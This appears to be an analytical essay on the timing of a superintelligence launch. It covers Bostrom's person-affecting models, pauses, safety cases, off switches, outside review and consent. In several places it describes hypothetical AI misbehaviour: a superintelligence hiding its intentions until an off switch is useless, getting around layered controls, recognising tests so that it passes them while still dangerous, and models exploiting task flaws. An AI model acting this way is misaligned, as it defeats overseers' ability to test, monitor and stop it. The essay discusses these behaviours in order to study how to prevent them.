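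Toby Ord questions whether speed has even the small benefit described in *Astronomical Waste*. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he considers what happens if all of humanity's future achievements come a year earlier. If some outside event ends humanity on a fixed date, people gain an extra year at the most advanced stage. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through a fatal invention, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year without gaining anything. Ord thinks we know too little about how humanity will end to be confident that faster progress is good, and suggests trying to change which kinds of progress come first.

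### What people alive now could gain

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out the best date on the person-affecting view. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive will otherwise die, and about 170,000 people already do every day.

His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

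(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when x is below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence only raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The limit is so high because the only alternative in this model is never launching.

### How long they should wait

Bostrom's next model therefore lets safety research lower the risk over time. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, which is 2.5% in the model, and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. Let r be the rate at which the launch risk falls. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The two effects balance when the launch risk reaches:

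p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below p*, launching immediately gives people alive now the longest lives on average. The formula closely resembles the ceiling from Binder's rule, but it uses a person's yearly chance of dying (2.5%) instead of the background hazard (perhaps 0.1%).

In the example of a 20% risk that halves every ten years, p* is about 26%, so the best choice for people alive now is to launch today. Their average remaining lifespan would be 1,120 years. If they waited 38 years, only about 39% of them would live to see the launch, and the average would fall to about 560 years.

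In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder concludes that people who mainly value their own survival should accept riskier launches than humanity as a whole should, so giving them better safety techniques may not always lower existential risk.

The best wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is better because waiting reduces the risk too little.

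Bostrom then changes the value he assigns to an extra year of life. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| What the model counts | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all equal | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29.1 years |
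| Life twice as good after the launch | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Each extra year worth less than the last | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years |

Discounting moves the best date later because most of the benefit lies centuries away. Under the paper's formulas, a 3% discount rate alone lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure, the most striking in the paper, therefore depends heavily on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as one next year.

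If life would be better after the launch, the best date is earlier, but only up to a point, because people also have more to lose. With the 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is best whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards. If life would be much better, discounting can even favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

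The last row reflects a common attitude to risk. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot. Allowing for this aversion, with a value taken from health economics, moves the best date later, but the accepted risks are still high, at about 21% in the second column when the launch goes ahead.

### When the benefit is wealth

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones starts with wealth instead. In his basic example, a planner can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner chooses when to switch it off, which ends both the growth and the risk.

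Another year is worthwhile if a 10% rise in consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything. This holds if people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts this ratio at six, and it rises as people get richer, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

The answer depends a lot on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown about 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%. If the AI's risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner would never turn it on in either case.

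Jones also considers AI that lowers death rates, and Bostrom notes that this greatly increases the risk the planner will accept. Extra consumption is worth less to someone who already has plenty, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. Two people who agree about the danger may therefore disagree about the best date because one expects AI to make the world richer and the other expects it to cure ageing.

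### Who among the living comes first

The best date also differs between people alive now. A healthy 25-year-old can wait twenty years for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old probably can't. People in poverty or constant pain have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

Many accounts of good policy give extra weight to helping the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this moves the best date earlier. He thinks that people in poor countries, though younger, have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so their youth is not a reason to wait.

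The conclusion changes if life beyond about seventy adds little, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. The young would then have the strongest claim, because they could still lose their normal lifespan, and the best date would be much later. Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it now. Even under present conditions, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

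### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study it and use it to do research. He expects progress to slow after that, as the easier problems run out. He assumes the following rates.

| Period | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | Up to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
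| First work on the finished system | 3.6 months | 70% |
| Further work with its help | 1 year | 25% |
| Slower progress on harder problems | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Basic research | Indefinite | 2% |

At these rates, the first sixteen months with the finished system cut the risk by nearly half. Before the system exists, the same reduction would take almost thirteen years at 5% a year. If developers have the system today and later progress slows to 5% a year, the best pause before launch is about sixteen months for a current risk of 20% or 50%, less than four months for a risk of 5%, and a little over six years for a risk of 80%.

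If people can also speed up development, they should often do so. Bostrom sums up the approach of speeding up and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, and the risk starts at 20% or 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best plan for people alive now is to skip all ten years if they can, then pause for sixteen months.

The exact lengths of the best pauses depend heavily on the assumed periods. Many of these pauses end when one period ends and progress slows, so a longer period of fast progress could justify a longer pause. The model also assumes that this period will be just as productive after a rushed start. If researchers need the early years to develop their methods, skipping those years is more harmful than the model assumes.

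A plan that responds to evidence is also better than a fixed date. Bostrom adds a test to his model that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times in five. People then launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People alive now are better off in the model, although existential risk is higher.

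Progress in ordinary medicine would favour waiting. If the death rate fell to its post-launch level as soon as the system existed, the best pause at a 50% risk would rise from sixteen months to more than six years in the slower-progress scenario. But systems close to AGI could also spread biological weapons or provoke a war. A sudden rise in deaths would shorten the best pause, and Bostrom thinks a rise is more likely than a sudden fall.

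### Whether the pause would happen

A leader with a rival close behind may not get sixteen months. Bostrom thinks the most attractive option is for the leader to pause and spend its lead on safety, partly because such a pause is unlikely to become permanent, but he admits that any lead is only a few months.

This matters a great deal for the first half of his advice. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and development normally takes ten years. Under the paper's formulas and middle settings, skipping the ten years is clearly better for people alive now if there is a full sixteen-month pause. With a pause of 3.6 months, skipping them makes almost no difference. With no pause, skipping them is clearly worse, because the risk at launch is 50% instead of 30%. So even someone who cares only about people alive now shouldn't rush development without good reason to expect a pause at the end.

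A government or an international agreement could make the pause last longer. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both sides might stop large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors verify that they had stopped. He is more worried about broad or permanent bans, and lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. Badly designed rules could produce paperwork without reducing the danger. AI development could move to less careful countries or, if the rules exempt national security, into military projects with less public oversight. A campaign for a pause could also persuade governments that AI is worth racing for, push AI companies to sideline safety researchers, or turn some supporters violent. If a pause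 caused a recession, countries might become more hostile to each other. Bostrom also lists the dangers of an overhang, longer exposure to other risks, and an enforcement system that becomes tyrannical.

A temporary pause might also never end. People might keep postponing the restart, as a swimmer at the edge of cold water may keep deciding to go in later. Even without such weakness of will, whoever is in charge at any given time may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

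Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. They also can't all happen to the same pause, since a pause that drives work underground is unlikely to hold back superintelligence forever. Several of them could also affect his own short pause. The list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that going without one would be safer.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. He leaves the impersonal view for possible future work and doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one of several moral views weighed together in a more plausible outlook.

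### What people alive now care about

A view that counts only the interests of people alive now can still count more than how long and how well they live. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later date but concern for parents favours an earlier one. He adds that AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

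His reply about parents is reasonable, but setting aside the wish for humanity to survive could change the answer. Another commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 5% a year, the best launch date for people's own lifespans is about nine years away, when the risk is 32%. If they give up the 10%, they can wait nearly 22 years, when the risk is about 16%, so a fairly modest concern for the future halves the risk they would take.

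Critics also argue that the person-affecting view would have led to terrible decisions in the past. Under the now-or-never formula, any earlier generation should have accepted a 96% chance of human extinction for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years, and we would probably not exist. Bostrom responds that voters and governments usually give even less weight to distant people than his analysis does, since they care little about foreigners alive today. That may be true, but it doesn't show that voters and governments have the right priorities.

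The 1,400-year figure is also open to question. If only 1% of people received the new medicine and everyone else kept their present 40 years, the average lifespan after a successful launch would be about 54 years. The now-or-never limit would then be 25% instead of 97%, and any risk would reduce the life expectancy of the other 99%. The model also treats death as the worst outcome. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of misery as bad as success would be good, the limit would be about 49%.

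Other commenters say the main calculations neglect alternative ways to live longer, such as better medicine or preserving bodies after death in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would justify waiting longer, but notes that longevity research has been slow and that very few people have chosen preservation.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to imposing the gamble without people's consent. His guess, which isn't based on a survey, is that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but he doesn't require unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

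Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. The commenter who raised people's wider preferences complained that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably decide, and that analysing the choice can still help. He added that one can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a company would need a separate justification for acting on it without asking anyone.

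A launch also differs from surgery in that it exposes everyone to the same risk, whereas a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it. Waiting harms people too, since some who would have accepted the risk will die before the launch. A majority vote wouldn't remove this conflict, because people on the losing side could still die as a result of a decision they opposed.

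## What it could mean to ensure a good outcome

OpenAI and Anthropic both use "ensure" to describe their missions. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it aims to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic aims to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. In November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future".

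Nobody can guarantee any of these things, so "ensure" has to mean something weaker. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes companies' safety policies as protocols to ensure that risks stay "at an acceptable level", but people can disagree about what level is acceptable.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. MIRI quotes both conditions in its treaty proposal.

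People also disagree about which outcomes are good. Bostrom and colleagues start from the aim of ensuring a widely appealing and inclusive future, which they admit is vague. They look for policy changes that people with different values could all support if superintelligence were coming, such as more effort on safety, and don't try to settle which values are right. This approach works fairly well for existential catastrophe, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. But even people who agree on that can disagree about how sure they need to be of avoiding it before launching a superintelligence.

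### Five readings and one decision

A promise to ensure that a launch goes well could mean any of the following:

- Developers prove that the system can't cause a catastrophe.
- People choose whatever plan makes a good outcome most likely.
- Nobody launches until the estimated risk is below a fixed limit.
- Nobody launches without evidence, outside review and public consent.
- People keep the ability to stop or correct the system.

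Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks called the "most likely" version maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome. An OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims too.

In an invented example, a developer can launch a superintelligence now, with an estimated 12% risk of existential catastrophe, or governments can agree to wait three years before anyone launches, which lowers the estimated risk to 8%. Well-informed people could defend any figure from 2% to 40% for launching now, and from 1% to 45% for waiting. The top of the range is higher for waiting because the agreement might fail and leave less careful developers racing in secret.

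| What "ensure" means | Launch now | Wait three years, then launch | What people would still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | No | No | Whether anyone could ever prove it |
| The most likely good outcome | No | Yes | Whether some other plan has a risk below 8% |
| A risk below 1% | No | No | What to do if every plan is over the limit |
| Evidence, review and consent | Not yet | Not yet | What reviewers find and what the public accepts |
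| The ability to stop or correct | Only if people could still shut the system down | Only if people could shut it down then, and repair a broken agreement | How well the controls would work against a superintelligence |

No one can yet prove that a superintelligence will lead to a good outcome. Mathematicians can prove that a simple program meets a written specification, but nobody has written a specification for leaving humanity in charge of its future. MIRI also points out that training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more inside a model, and that no one can say with certainty how the model will act in unfamiliar situations.

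Under maxipok, waiting is better because it gives a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe rather than 88%. But a plan with a 60% risk of catastrophe would also be the right choice if every alternative were riskier. A company could therefore honestly claim to be ensuring a good outcome in this sense while expecting a catastrophe.

Someone who compared only the worst cases would launch now, since 40% is lower than 45%. That reason is fragile, because the choice would reverse if people had put the top of the range for waiting at 38%, even if their best estimate were still 8%.

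The 8% figure assumes that the agreement has an 80% chance of holding, in which case the risk is 3.5%, and a 20% chance of failing, in which case it is 26%. Given those two risks, waiting is safer than launching now as long as the agreement's chance of failing is below about 38%. But even if the agreement were certain to hold, the risk would still be above 1%.

A fixed limit works best when there is a safe alternative. An airline can ground a plane that isn't safe to fly. In the example, governments could also refuse to allow a launch after three years, but a longer wait would give the agreement more time to fail. They would need another rule for choosing among plans that all exceed the limit, and maxipok could be that rule.

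### Keeping the ability to stop

Carlsmith calls preparing to restrain AI "building the brakes". He thinks the case for having that option is strong even for people who aren't yet convinced they will need it. For example, a government could now set up inspections and a legal power to halt training, and decide later whether to use them.

Developers are also building ways to stop their own systems. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can now stop research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built the control into the equipment that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team adding its own off switch.

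An off switch is useful for a model that misbehaves during training. It wouldn't stop a stolen copy, and a superintelligence might hide its intentions until nobody could use the switch. If a system could take over, people may have to stop before launching it. This counts in favour of waiting in the example, because people who wait can still launch later but may not be able to undo a launch.

### What other industries count as safe enough

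MIRI considers even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and compares it with the risks of nuclear power. It argues that people routinely take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a reactor running for 60 years has about a 0.6% chance of such an accident, and even then its containment building should keep most of the radiation in. Aviation regulators expect each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours.

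A 1% limit on existential risk would therefore allow a higher chance of human extinction than the benchmark allows for damage to one reactor over 60 years. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths.

The aviation figure comes from accident records, and no similar record exists for superintelligence launches. European certification guidance explains that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred system failures that could be catastrophic. Dividing this risk among them gives one in a billion per flight hour for each.

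Engineers can also estimate the risk of rare accidents from the failure rates of parts. If each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 uses, both fail together once in a million uses, provided the failures are unrelated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach for AI, with several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still help.

But the layers may share a weakness. If each of four independent layers misses one dangerous action in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. If there is also a 2% chance that the model can get around all four at once, the risk is about 2%, and improving any single layer barely lowers it.

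### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that such evidence is usually presented in a safety case, which they define as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. They trace the formal beginnings of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

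According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines say developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, keep records that no one can alter, and monitor agents with a system that can pause a run automatically. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and halt training if that recognition passes a set threshold. The guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

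By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release. This is progress towards a procedure, but the bodies it named for checking these decisions are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such checks are weaker than review by outsiders who can block a decision.

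OpenAI's standard is also qualitative. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two reviewers could agree about all the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether its safeguards were sufficient.

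Carlsmith thinks that a private company whose mistakes might kill everyone should have a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks the law should forbid the company to go ahead until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards.

### What a safety case could prove about a superintelligence

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe, which show why the task gets harder as AI improves. A developer can argue that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Once the system is no longer too weak, the developer can argue that its controls would stop the system, or that the system wouldn't cause harm even if it could. Finally, it can rely on the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

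A superintelligence could almost certainly cause a catastrophe and might get past any controls people designed, so its developer would have to show that it was trustworthy. An AI adviser might help, but someone would first have to make a safety case for the adviser.

Testing alone can't support a very low figure. Suppose a system fails each realistic test with an unknown probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes n tests in a row with probability:

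(1 − p)^n

Testers need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure per trial is below 1%, and about three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. They can't launch a superintelligence 300 times, so they would have to use tests that resemble a launch. A system that could distinguish these tests from a real launch might pass them all and still be dangerous.

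Reviewers also have to allow for mistakes in the safety case itself. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million but has a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and the risk in that case is 12%. The overall risk is then about 0.12%, or one in 830. Refining the one-in-a-million figure would make almost no difference. To bring their overall estimate down to about one in a million, reviewers would need to be more than 99.999% sure that the safety case had no such error.

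Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Without such arguments, reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pushed to continue. He expects dangerous development would go on with "a stamp of approval". Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

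His other objection is that companies can create danger without releasing a model, because thieves could steal their methods. A rule that halts companies only when they get close to a dangerous release may also leave too little time to stop, or to negotiate with other countries. Westover, writing on the AI Futures Project's blog, would restrict AI research now and develop better ways to assess risk in the meantime.

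These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but the documents are still useful. When a company has to write down why it trusts a system, outsiders can criticize specific claims, and a weak argument may be easier to spot on paper than in a private conversation.

### Who reviews and who consents

The Statement on Superintelligence asks for both scientific consensus and public support because scientists can say how likely a catastrophe is, and the public can say whether that risk is worth taking. A launch with a 12% risk would be just as dangerous if 70% of people approved it. A company that launched at a 0.5% risk without asking anyone would meet a 1% limit, but it would still be imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it.

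Both conditions need more detail before anyone could apply them. The part of the Statement that MIRI quotes doesn't specify what share of scientists would make a broad consensus or how much risk would count as safe. In the example, informed estimates of the risk of launching now range from 2% to 40%, so launching now would clearly fail the test. After three years, scientists might agree that the system was safe, or they might be as divided as before.

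It is also unclear whose consent would be enough. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Consent should also be informed, so voters in the example would need to hear the whole range from 2% to 40%, and that waiting carries its own risk.

OpenAI has accepted part of this idea. In a September 2026 post, the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, shouldn't go ahead until it is safe. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that the decision must also depend on "informed democratic choices". That is a higher standard than a company's own safety review, though the phrase doesn't specify which voters would decide.

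Besides the power to block dangerous models, Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to build its successor, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación, in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic itself has started waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on the next one's capabilities. A waiting period gives reviewers time to find problems, but someone still has to decide which problems would justify stopping the project.

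### What one developer can promise

Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world that the designer controls. An aircraft maker, for example, can vouch for its engines but not for the weather. If the boundary is too small, the designer ignores risks it is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks it can't control. Engineers also state the conditions in which they expect the system to be safe, such as a range of temperatures or wind speeds.

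A superintelligence would be difficult to assess in this way because it could change the conditions around it. Even a developer that got everything right couldn't guarantee that no rival would launch a worse system. It could at most ensure something about its own system and conduct. OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), similarly admits in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone.

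Whether a developer should launch can depend on whether it wants to ensure its own system's safety or the world's. Suppose its system carries a 12% existential risk, its rival's carries a 20% risk, and the first system launched determines the outcome. If the developer stops, it ensures that its own system won't kill anyone. But if the rival is 70% likely to launch, the risk to the world is 14%, higher than the 12% risk if the developer had launched. If the rival is only 50% likely to launch, the risk is 10%, and stopping is better for the world too.

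A developer that promises to ensure a good outcome for the world could therefore justify either hurrying or stopping, depending on what it guesses about its rival. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Altman and Brockman likewise give keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

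These positions are compatible, since the right speed could lie in between. But outsiders can't tell from the aim alone whether a company is living up to it. They could check a narrower promise, such as not launching until named outside reviewers agree that the risk is below 1%. OpenAI comes closer to a promise about its own conduct in a September 2026 essay, which commits it to hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", though it would still decide for itself when that was needed.

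### When nobody knows the odds

Experts disagree widely about the risk. MIRI cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put the chance that AI turns out catastrophic at 20%, and Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%. The questions differ, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a catastrophe.

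Philosophers and policy analysts call it deep uncertainty when people don't know the probabilities and can't agree on how to work them out. One response is to average the estimates. If half the experts say 4% and half say 20%, the average is 12%. Someone who uses that average and has to decide immediately and only once would make the same decision as if every expert had said 12%.

But the disagreement matters if someone could find out who is right. Suppose the risk of launching now is either 2% or 40%, and waiting carries a risk of 8% in both cases. An average of 12% implies about a 74% chance that the true figure is 2%. If a quick test could reliably show which figure was true, people would launch at 2% and wait at 40%. The overall risk would be about 3.6%, less than half the 8% risk of waiting without a test.

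The benefit depends heavily on how good the test is. If it missed half of the dangerous systems, the overall risk would be 7.8%, barely better than waiting. If it missed more than about 53%, waiting would be better even when a system passed. The benefit is also smaller if a system that is dangerous now would still be fairly dangerous in three years. If waiting carried a 5% risk in the safer case and about 16% in the more dangerous one, even the perfect test would lower the overall risk only to 5.8%.

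Evidence gained by waiting is useful only if it could change what people do. If a government has already decided to launch in three years, learning in the second year that the system is dangerous helps only if it can use that knowledge to make the system safer. This is another argument for Carlsmith's brakes, and it fits Bostrom's finding that a plan that responds to test results does better than a fixed launch date.

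The probabilities also depend on people's choices. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers and societies can change the size of the risk, so people were wrong to think of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In the example, reducing the agreement's chance of failing from 20% to 10% would cut the risk of waiting from 8% to about 5.8%.

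Amodei goes further and says that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Zvi agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But it doesn't follow that careful work and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence. If alignment turned out to be very hard, even the best available choices might leave a risk far above 1%, and developers could stay under the limit only by not launching.

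People can sometimes decide whether to speed up or slow down AI development without knowing the exact risk. Westover thinks incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed isn't safe. He also warns that a pause could last too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. Someone who accepts both points could favor slowing down now, but would still need better evidence to decide when to speed up again.
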